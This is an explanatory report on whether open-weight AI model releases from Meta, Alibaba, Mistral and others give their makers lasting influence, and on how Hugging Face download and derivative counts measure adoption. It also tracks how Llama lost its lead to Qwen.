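# Do open-weight AI model releases build lasting influence, or do they only spread capabilities?

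## What is an open-weight model, and what would count as lasting influence?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) anyone can download and run. Meta in the United States, Alibaba in China and Mistral in France all give such models away, although training a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips. Companies and governments often defend these releases by arguing that whoever supplies the models others build on gains lasting influence over what they build. Sceptics argue that anyone who has the weights can alter them or switch to a better model, so the releaser spreads capabilities around the world but keeps little influence.

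### From the developer to the user

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long calculation. A computer turns the text into numbers and combines them, by multiplying and adding, with other numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. When training ends, what the model has learned is stored in the weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

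Most people never handle a model's weights. They type a prompt into a company's app, or their software sends one through the company's programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Gardels quotes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, says that nobody outside the company can see a closed model's weights, and users can only send a prompt and wait. The company can also raise its price, change the model overnight or close a user's account.

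A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware without any connection to the developer, who cannot recall it. The largest models need more hardware than most users own, so many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which may have no ties to the developer. American firms such as DeepInfra and Cerebras run Chinese models in American data centres, and Turtel points out in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that the Chinese developers receive no data or revenue from this use. Some licences now try to change that. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

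"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though politicians and companies use the two interchangeably. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many people think true open-source AI also requires the training data and code, which few developers publish. With only the weights, a user can modify a model but cannot retrace how the developer made it, and so does not learn how to build its successor.

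A *base model* is the released model that someone else modifies. *Fine-tuning* means training it further on new examples, say a few thousand legal questions with good answers, so that the weights shift a little towards the new task. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A cheaper variant leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's behaviour. People also merge models by combining their weights, or compress them. A *quantized version* is a compressed model that stores each weight less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Published models made in any of these ways are *derivatives*, and most of them appear on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. Developers usually release a *model family*, which is a group of related models of several sizes under one name, such as Llama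 or Qwen.

Alibaba's Qwen shows how an open-weight model can reach users through versions made by other organisations. Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens (word pieces), with support for 119 languages, and put the weights online. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted them to the languages of Southeast Asia and published the result as Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 in late 2025. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) presents this as a success for Chinese technology. A bank in Jakarta could now download the Singaporean model, fine-tune it on its own correspondence and use it to run a chatbot on its website. The bank's customers would be using Alibaba's work without seeing Alibaba's name. Some derivatives are used directly in industry. The Chinese display maker BOE combined domestic open models with its production-line data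 to build a system that spots microscopic defects in display panels and plans the repair.

Both sides of the argument can cite Alibaba's experience in Singapore. The regional model has Alibaba's brand in its name, and AI Singapore speaks of a collaboration. But Alibaba cannot take the weights back, and Sharma observes that Southeast Asia's flagship models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases to avoid depending on either country.

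### From Llama to the Chinese lead

Developers' first choice of base model has changed several times since 2023. The dates below come mainly from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, and from Meinhardt and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta releases the first LLaMA, in four sizes; researchers quickly adopt it as their default |
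| Late 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and Europe briefly leads in adoption |
| April–July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 and 3.1, and the lead passes to the United States |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5, the start of its rise as a base for derivatives |
| December 2024–January 2025 | The Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek releases V3 and then R1, a "reasoning" model that shocks investors |
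| April 2025 | Llama 4 and Qwen3 appear in the same month |
| June 2025 | Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, releases the weights of Ernie 4.5 |
| Late July 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones in all-time downloads |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| September 2025 | Qwen passes Llama in all-time downloads |
| July–August 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, and Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B |
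| November 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model yet |

Chinese models made up the majority of Hugging Face's most popular open models in an autumn survey the company published on 1 December 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026).

Many Chinese labs started by building on Llama and its architecture, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount. By the measures that advocates of openness cite, Meta then had influence over Chinese AI. Within about two years, Chinese developers had their own base models and were taking Meta's users. Supplying the foundation for their early work had not given Meta the power to keep those developers on Llama.

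### What the releasers expect

Meta made the best-known corporate case for open models in July 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals, and wanted open models to become the industry standard too. Part of his aim was defensive. Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta's products for years, and he argued that no rival could do the same to Meta in AI if the world built its tools around Llama. He also conceded a point that supports sceptics of lasting influence, which is that competition is so fierce that giving away any one model does not give away much of an advantage.

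A year later, the U.S. government extended the claim from companies to countries. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* says that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", that this gives them "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values". The plan doesn't explain how such influence would work. Nathan Lambert comes closer to explaining it in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the August 2025 essay that launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. Lambert argues that builders who give a technology away gain "mindshare" and a quiet kind of soft power, as happened with open-source software. The essay's example is a popular line of research on training models by reward. Researchers had done most of this work on Qwen because it was good at mathematics and code, so American scientists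 were spending their effort on learning how a Chinese company's model behaves.

Chinese government documents are more open about seeking influence when they address domestic officials than when they address other countries. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July, emphasizes sharing. It calls AI an "international public good" and urges countries to build "cross-border open-source communities" and lower the barriers to using the technology. It doesn't claim that openness will bring China influence. Chinese ministries kept to this tone in a further plan a year later, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But in August 2025, China's State Council told ministries and provinces to develop "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools" in *Deepening the Implementation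 of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). That goal is about the influence of projects, and the document doesn't say what the influence is for.

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed the newest corporate statement on open weights, the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They told policymakers that open weights would "extend American technological leadership" and told customers that open weights would keep them from being locked into a single provider. They also granted that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control". These claims can all be true only if leadership depends on something other than keeping users.

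With the missing steps filled in, advocates argue roughly that a free and capable model attracts users, some of whom make tools, tutorials and fine-tunes for it, and that later users pick the same family because those tools already exist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a passage that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, adds that such communities' improvements often benefit the original developer and entrench its position. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) write in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that, over time, the dominant models determine which languages software supports well, which cultural assumptions it carries and whose companies set the technical defaults. They also concede that leadership in open models can change hands "within a single model generation", which weakens their argument because defaults that last one generation do not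 determine much.

Sceptics argue that users can copy, alter and replace an open-weight model whenever they like, and its developer cannot stop them. In their view, a free release therefore spreads capabilities to everyone, including rivals, and leaves the developer only with popularity that lasts until a better model appears.

### Soft power, lock-in and leverage

Much of the dispute comes from running together three different things that people mean by influence.

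*Soft power* is the oldest of the terms. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined it, told the columnist Trudy Rubin in 2009 that you can get what you want from other people by threatening them, paying them, or getting them to want it too. Soft power is the third of these. Nye's book *Soft Power* (2004) gives the example of young people behind the Iron Curtain who listened to American music and news on Radio Free Europe. Nobody paid or forced them, and the attraction worked in America's favour. But liking a country's products is not enough. Nye (2021), *American Soft Power and Smart Power*, gives the counterexample of Kim Jong Il, the North Korean dictator, who enjoyed Hollywood films but was unlikely to change his nuclear weapons programme because of them. Similarly, people who download Qwen or Llama want the product, but it has yet to be shown that they now want anything else its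 maker wants. Ng thinks that language models go further than films, because a model asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989 will give an answer that reflects its home country's values. This is a reasonable conjecture about an unmodified model, but it may or may not hold for a copy that a foreign company has retrained for its own customers.

*Lock-in* is the state in which users stay with a supplier because switching would take more money and effort than a better alternative is worth. It doesn't require attraction. Turtel argues that AI is unlike Windows in this respect. Moving from Windows to Linux meant rewriting nearly everything from scratch, so a company could resent Microsoft and remain a customer for decades. Language models take ordinary language as input, the same prompt works on many of them, and a developer who uses a hosting service can often change models by editing one parameter.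 Turtel writes, "Lock-in doesn't exist here." That is persuasive for the developer who only sends prompts, but less so for AI Singapore, which changed the weights themselves and would have to repeat its training on any new base.

*Leverage* is the ability to extract concessions by threatening to withhold something that others depend on. In 2026 the White House shut off foreign access to Fable 5, a powerful closed model from the American company Anthropic, and restored it after a review. Gardels mentions no demand attached to the shutdown, so the American government demonstrated its leverage more than it used it. Ng thinks the shutdown damaged America's soft power and led other governments to look for open weights, which nobody can take back from a country that already has a copy.

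Any of the three can therefore exist without the others, and they can even work against each other. For example, a firm might have built so much around Llama that leaving would take a year. The firm is locked in, but Meta has no leverage through the model the firm already runs, because the firm has its own copy. Being locked in also doesn't mean that the firm admires Meta or the United States.

### Four tests

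User counts alone don't show which of these, if any, an open release produces. In 2026, a contributor to Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, called Qwen's derivatives "a measure of ecosystem power" but acknowledged that downloads alone do not translate into products or revenue. Four questions are more useful. Each applies separately to the company and its country, since Alibaba could profit from Qwen without Beijing gaining anything, or Beijing could gain without Alibaba profiting.

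The test of lock-in is whether users stay with a model family when a better rival appears. A family that keeps releasing the best model will keep its users even if all of them would leave for something better, so its success while it leads is little evidence of lock-in. Periods when a leader falls behind are more informative. Existing systems and new projects should be looked at separately, because existing systems may keep running on a model for years while every new project uses a rival. Influence should count as lasting only if a good part of a family's following survives at least one generation of stronger competitors.

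One test of lasting influence is whether the developer's training persists in modified copies. Hopes for "American values" and fears of Chinese censorship both assume that it does. In the easy version of the test, someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, such as answering bank customers, without trying to remove anything. In the hard version, someone deliberately tries to remove the original behaviour. A trait could survive the first and not the second, and it would then influence only users who don't try to remove it.

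One test of lasting influence is whether a release brings the developer anything of value. The most obvious return is money from paid hosting, cloud services or licence fees, and People's Daily claims that companies can build sustainable businesses this way. Revenue the company would have earned without the release does not count. Reputation, recruits and improvements made by outsiders do, as would political goodwill towards the country if it could be shown to result from the release. Turtel raises the possibility that free Chinese models push down the prices American labs can charge and make their research harder to finance. That would be a real effect even if users felt no loyalty to the developer.

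Another test is whether the developer or its government can withhold something users need. They cannot withhold weights that someone has already downloaded. The advocates' best reply is Sharma's, which compares open models with Huawei's telecom equipment because a country that has built on a Chinese model family needs the improved weights that the lab has yet to publish. China is reportedly considering export controls on its most advanced models. The strength of this threat depends on the first test. Sharma accepts that a ministry is still only "a shopper" if it can retrain on an American model next quarter.

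## What do download and derivative counts measure?

Any study of whether a model family keeps its users has to start from public counts, most of which come from the Hugging Face Hub. These counts record requests for files, which are a rough guide to how many people use a model. In 2026, published totals for Qwen ranged from 700 million downloads to more than 3 billion, and estimates of China's share of downloads range from 5% to 56%. Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different models, periods and websites.

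### How the Hub counts a download

The Hugging Face Hub usually measures a model's downloads by counting requests for config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure and that software reads before loading the weights. A large model's weights fill many files, so counting every file would count one user many times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for config.json adds one to the total, even a request only for details such as the file's size. A program may send such a request to check that its saved copy is still current, so the count can rise without anyone downloading the weights.

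Automated tests inflate download counts. Software teams often have a server rerun their tests whenever someone changes the code, and each run can fetch a model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses.

Download counts can also understate use by large organizations. A bank that copies Qwen to its own servers once and uses it to serve a million customers may add only one download. A hobby project whose tests run fifty times a day can add fifty downloads daily. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and note that cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models.

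The download counter also has faults. In June 2026 a developer noticed that the all-time total for one small Qwen model had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, though a cumulative count should never fall. Hugging Face's staff replied in the forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that this was a known issue. In *Report*, another user, llama-anon, asked whether the counter was broken after one audio model showed 758 million downloads in a month. Some publishers' counters have instead stayed at zero. A reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that this happens when users download the weights without requesting the file that triggers the count.

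Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 to remove many repeat downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that the Hub's public counters totaled 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, about twenty times as many. The 200-download rule removed only 2.4% of downloads, so repeat requests probably account for most of the difference.

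Longpre and colleagues also excluded downloads of any model more than a year old from their rankings, because automated systems keep fetching old models long after people have moved to better ones. This makes sense for finding out what developers currently prefer, but it is less suitable for studying lock-in. Lock-in would show up as firms still downloading a three-year-old Llama, and the rule excludes those downloads along with the automated ones.

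### What counts as a derivative

Derivative counts add up the entries in a Hub field called base_model, where someone who uploads a modified model can name the model it came from. Uploaders often leave the field blank, which is partly why Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 popular models. The counts also exclude fine-tunes that companies keep private.

The count also gives every derivative equal weight, however much work it took. A research institute may spend months adapting Qwen to a new language, while a hobbyist can convert it in minutes to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the Hub held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models by August 2026, and Qwen's own team had published only 54 of them. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions from their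 derivative counts, along with any derivative that has five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

A derivative model's downloads can be credited either to its uploader or to the developer of its base model. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model. Counting by uploader credits all of these downloads to DeepSeek, while counting by base model credits them to Alibaba, which developed Qwen. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and sometimes use the second. The choice matters a good deal because three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

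### Token share on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send prompts to many companies' models. A model's *token share* is the fraction of the text processed there that goes through that model. Unlike download counts, token share measures how much people run a model, but only among one marketplace's customers. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they thought its selection of models and its user base were too limited, and its figures were skewed towards models that developers can't reach through an API elsewhere.

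Lambert and Brand's series is narrower still, since it includes only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share in the series fell to zero by August 2025 because no Llama model made the top ten, but some developers may still have been using Llama through OpenRouter.

Models also rank differently by token share than by downloads. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash took 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's series in January 2026, a month after its release, without a comparable number of downloads. It has 309 billion parameters, so most people would pay a host to run it rather than download it.

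### Three totals for Qwen

Lambert and Brand count 942.1 million downloads of Qwen's language models from the Hub between November 2023 and March 2026. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months.

In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of that year alone. This covers nearly everything Qwen publishes on the Hub, since TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* gives 2.061 billion with every repository included. Hugging Face's total is more than double Lambert and Brand's because Qwen's downloads were growing fast, and probably also because it includes kinds of model that they leave out, such as embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search.

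Alibaba gave its figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in an emailed statement. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) says that Qwen accumulated them in the past six months, but that is probably a mistake. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a reprinted China Daily story, and *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (eWeek, 2026) both describe the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site.

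The download counts support reading the 3 billion as an all-time total. In January 2026 the Qwen team reported 700 million all-time downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding the 2.045 billion for January to July gives about 2.75 billion, which leaves about 250 million for ModelScope, other sites and the first half of August. If Qwen had gained all 3 billion in six months, about a billion would have had to come from other platforms.

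KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported "over one billion downloads" in the same month that the Qwen team reported 700 million. KrASIA attributes the billion to Hugging Face, but the figure makes more sense as a total for all platforms. TNW treats Alibaba's figure of 3 billion as an exaggeration of Hugging Face's count, but that criticism is unfair if Alibaba was adding up downloads over several years and from several websites.

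Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 derivatives is harder to check, because the press accounts don't explain what it counted. Hugging Face found 151,448 on the Hub, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had, and 180 to 210 new ones were appearing each day, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba may have used a looser counting rule, though this is a guess. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 if it included every model that tagged Qwen. If the ratio stayed the same, the looser rule would have given about 270,000 in August, and models on other sites could make up the rest. Hugging Face's 151,448 is better for comparing Qwen with Llama, because it counted both families itself on the same site.

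### China's share of downloads

Estimates of China's share of downloads vary even more than estimates of Qwen's totals. The table adds one from AI World, a site that publishes charts of AI data. Lambert and Brand's estimate comes from their totals of 1.15 billion Chinese downloads out of 2.04 billion.

| China's share | Source | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | All models from the 50 most-downloaded publishers, repeat requests included | All time to October 2025 |
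| 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model, created within the period; one download per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 |
| 41% | Hugging Face | Hub downloads, filter not stated | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Over 45% | AI World | The most popular recent models, up to a year after release | 2025 |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 |

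The difference between 17.1% and 41% seems to come mostly from models not assigned to a country. Longpre and colleagues attributed 33.8% of downloads to unaffiliated users and 23.8% to international or online groups. Excluding both categories raises China's share from 17.1% to 40% and America's from 15.8% to 37%. Hugging Face's shares were 41% for China and, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, 36.5% for the United States. The periods are six months apart, but the shares are close enough to suggest that Hugging Face calculated its shares using only models with a known home country.

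The 5.2% figure is low because most downloads on the Hub are of small models for jobs such as classifying text, and Chinese developers publish few of these. The figure also includes years before Chinese labs released much, and it mostly leaves out users in China, where Hugging Face is not accessible. Lambert and Brand's figure is so high partly because they exclude small classifiers. Their 56% and AI World's 45% are more relevant than the lower figures to the question of who supplies the language models that others build on, although neither excludes repeat requests.

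Counts by country also depend on where the publisher has its headquarters. American organisations based most of their 2026 releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. A count by publisher would classify all of these releases as American.

### Small models dominate

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of repositories and in small models. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, while those above 100 billion, which get most of the press coverage, account for 1%.

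The most downloaded model on the Hub in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meanings of sentences. Friedman calculated in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the top 3,000 models. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. The account that publishes it began at a university laboratory in Darmstadt, but few people would take its downloads as evidence that Germany has great influence over the world's AI.

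Hugging Face's spring report probably misstates how concentrated downloads are. It attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models, but Longpre and colleagues, whose research the report uses, give that percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week between 2020 and 2025.

Longpre and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. Four developers with a quarter of downloads each would give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a monopoly would give 1. The index fell after 2022, when thousands of hobbyists started publishing their own versions of image generators, and began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gathered downloads.

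Qwen's lead depends heavily on small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with eight billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in total, about as many as all the models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Small models are cheap to run, which is a good reason to choose them but also makes them convenient for automated tests.

To correct for size, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

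RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C10(b,t)

Here *m* is the model, *t* is the number of days since its release, and D(m,t) is its total downloads by day *t*. The model's size class, *b*, is one of seven, ranging from under one billion parameters to over 250 billion. C10(b,t) is the tenth-highest download count that leading models in that class had reached by the same age. Lambert and Brand use tenth place instead of an average because one exceptionally popular model can raise the average about tenfold. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that benchmark.

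Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The benchmark at that age for models with one to five billion parameters was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but it scored 13.1 because models of its size usually get far fewer downloads than models as small as Qwen3.5-4B.

RAM doesn't correct for automated requests, because it still uses the Hub's raw download counts. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release and a RAM score of only 0.59. Within the next three months, its total reached 16 million. We can't tell from the counts whether users discovered the model late or an automated system began downloading it.

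### What the counts leave out

Better data exist, but outsiders rarely see them. Organisations on Hugging Face's most expensive plan can buy logs that show the country and an anonymised user code for each request, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Alibaba could use such logs to estimate how many different people download Qwen and where they are. It would still miss copies shared inside companies and models run through a hosting service.

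Hugging Face reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, have made tens of millions of requests to the Hub. When an agent rather than the user picks the model, the download may be weak evidence of what the user prefers.

Download counts also don't measure revenue, because they don't track whether a user later pays for the developer's cloud services or uses a competitor's.

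Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of dependence than downloads, because rebuilding them on a new base model takes work. But 85.6% of the models on the Hub have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, so many derivatives may have no users.

Dependence is the hardest thing to infer from any of these numbers. A company might download Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss every day to compare them, ready to switch whenever one pulls ahead. It would add hundreds of downloads a year to each family's total without depending on any of them. Another company might have downloaded Llama 3.1 once in 2024 and rebuilt its customer service around it. Switching to another model would be expensive for that company, but it would have added only one download to Llama's total.

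## Did Mistral and Llama keep their users, and is Qwen keeping its own?

Mistral, Llama and Qwen have each in turn been the most popular base for new derivatives. Mistral and Llama lost most of their share of new projects within about two years, although people still download their old models in large numbers. If building on a model family locked developers in, both should have kept most of their following for years after falling behind. Qwen still leads in downloads and derivatives, so it hasn't yet faced the same test.

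### How fast the leaders lost new projects

The best evidence on new projects is Lambert and Brand's monthly data on new derivatives on the Hugging Face Hub. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Europe's share, almost all of it Mistral's, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Over the same two years, Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69%.

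A half-life makes the two declines easier to compare. It is the time a share would take to halve if it shrank at a constant rate. For a share that falls from s₀ to s₁ in *t* months, the formula is

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(s₀/s₁)

Europe's share fell by a factor of 14.5 in 25 months, halving about every six and a half months. Llama's fell by a factor of four in 18 months, halving every nine months. A leader losing share at Llama's rate would keep about 40% of it after one year, and at Europe's rate about 28%.

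Llama's share did not fall at a constant rate, though. According to Lambert and Brand, the shares stabilized from about May 2025, and Llama and Google's Gemma family each kept roughly a tenth of new derivatives through March 2026. Llama therefore lost three quarters of its peak share in about nine months and very little over the next ten. Mistral's share did not stabilize at a comparable level.

A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer users, because total downloads were growing so fast. All-time downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Europe's share of that total fell from 19% to 8%, but European models gained 98 million downloads during the year, compared with 65 million in the whole period before it.

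Llama's derivatives kept growing too. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) put them at 27,000 in February. In August, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes, the company reported that Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Developers published roughly 5,000 new Llama derivatives in half a year, while Qwen gained about 38,000. Much of Llama's fall in share came from developers choosing Qwen for new projects, but the counts don't show how many existing Llama users switched.

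Llama had the most tools and tutorials in 2024, but within a year most people starting new projects were building on another model family. This counts against the advocates' argument that existing tools and tutorials draw later users to the leading family.

### Old models that people still download

Existing systems are different. Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026. The table shows the most downloaded model in each class alongside Qwen's most downloaded model in that class.

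| Size in parameters | Most downloaded model | Qwen's most downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) | The same |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) | The same |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million) |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6 million) |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3 million) |
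| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4 million) |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8 million) |

Qwen led only the two smallest size classes, and Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, still led two others. Between 100 and 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b ranked first and Mistral models took the next four places.

These are all-time totals, so they favour older models, but age alone doesn't explain Llama's position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was downloaded 152.4 million times in 22 months, or about seven million times a month. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, averaged slightly less than five million downloads a month over its first 13 months.

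People kept downloading Llama after it lost the lead. Its total downloads grew from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which Lambert and Brand's Interconnects project published in early 2026, found that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, although Meta was neither updating nor supporting it. By the summer, Meta no longer led the Western companies. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 up to Hugging Face's August report, and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026). Qwen had about nine times as many as Meta.

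Some models stay in use much longer than this. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 date from 2022, before the first Llama, Mistral or Qwen model existed. Companies keep using some old models for comparing texts because replacing one means reprocessing everything they have indexed with it.

Automated tests aside, a company that still downloads Llama 3.1 in 2026 may be locked in, or the model may work well enough that the company has no reason to look for another. Download counts don't show which.

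### Why Llama fell

Several things besides weak lock-in could explain Llama's decline. Meta disappointed developers with Llama 4, then released little for over a year. Llama's licence had conditions that many competitors' licences lacked, and Qwen came in more sizes. The order of events helps show how much each of these mattered.

Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to about a tenth by May 2025. A bad Llama 4 release can't have caused much of this decline, because Llama 4 came out in April 2025, eight months after the decline began. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise as a base for derivatives to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, one month after Llama's peak.

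Llama 4 seems to have played a somewhat larger role in Meta's loss of users on OpenRouter. Meta's share of open-model tokens there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, and by August no Llama model was left in the monthly top ten. Lambert and Brand describe this as a collapse following Llama 4. DeepSeek is at least as likely a cause, because it had released V3 in December and R1 in January, and by June it had up to 75.6% of the tokens. A strong Llama 4 might have won those users back.

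Llama 4 was also too large for most Llama users. Meta released it in two versions, both with more than 100 billion parameters, while models under 10 billion account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. A developer running Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics card had no Llama 4 model of similar size to move to. None of the seventy models on the May 2026 lists is a Llama 4 model.

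Slow releases are a better explanation for Llama's failure to recover than for its initial decline. Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in the second half of 2024, as Llama's share of derivatives was starting to drop. Mistral and Google kept releasing models throughout, but Lambert and Brand found that adoption of those models still stagnated relative to Qwen's. Frequent releases may be necessary to keep a lead, but they weren't enough for Mistral or Google.

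The licence is probably a minor cause. Llama's terms require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and developers must put "Llama" in the names of their derivatives. Qwen's terms are mostly looser. But Llama rose to 44% under terms like these, and it took the lead from Mistral 7B, which had the more permissive Apache licence. Lambert and Brand cite Llama 3's "permissive license" as a reason for its success. The conditions may have mattered more once a comparable model was available without them.

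Qwen's range of sizes is a better explanation. Hugging Face describes Qwen as a family that developers reuse as a component in many different settings, with no single version dominating. Analysts at theCUBE Research argue that a developer can start with a small Qwen model on local hardware and move to a large hosted one without leaving the family, and that such a family can become a standard. But Llama had much the same range in 2024, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-405B, and that did not protect it. Qwen's advantage may have come from renewing the whole range with each generation, which Meta stopped doing with Llama 4.

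Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to take the best one by default. On Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese models kept the lead through January 2026.

These explanations all depend on weak lock-in. Developers who found it too hard to leave Llama would have stayed with it through a disappointing release and the long gap that followed. But developers could choose a base for each new project almost freely, and from late 2024 Meta gave them fewer reasons to choose Llama.

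### Meta's return

Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). A month later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed the return of "a major US lab", presumably Meta, to open weights among the summer's main events.

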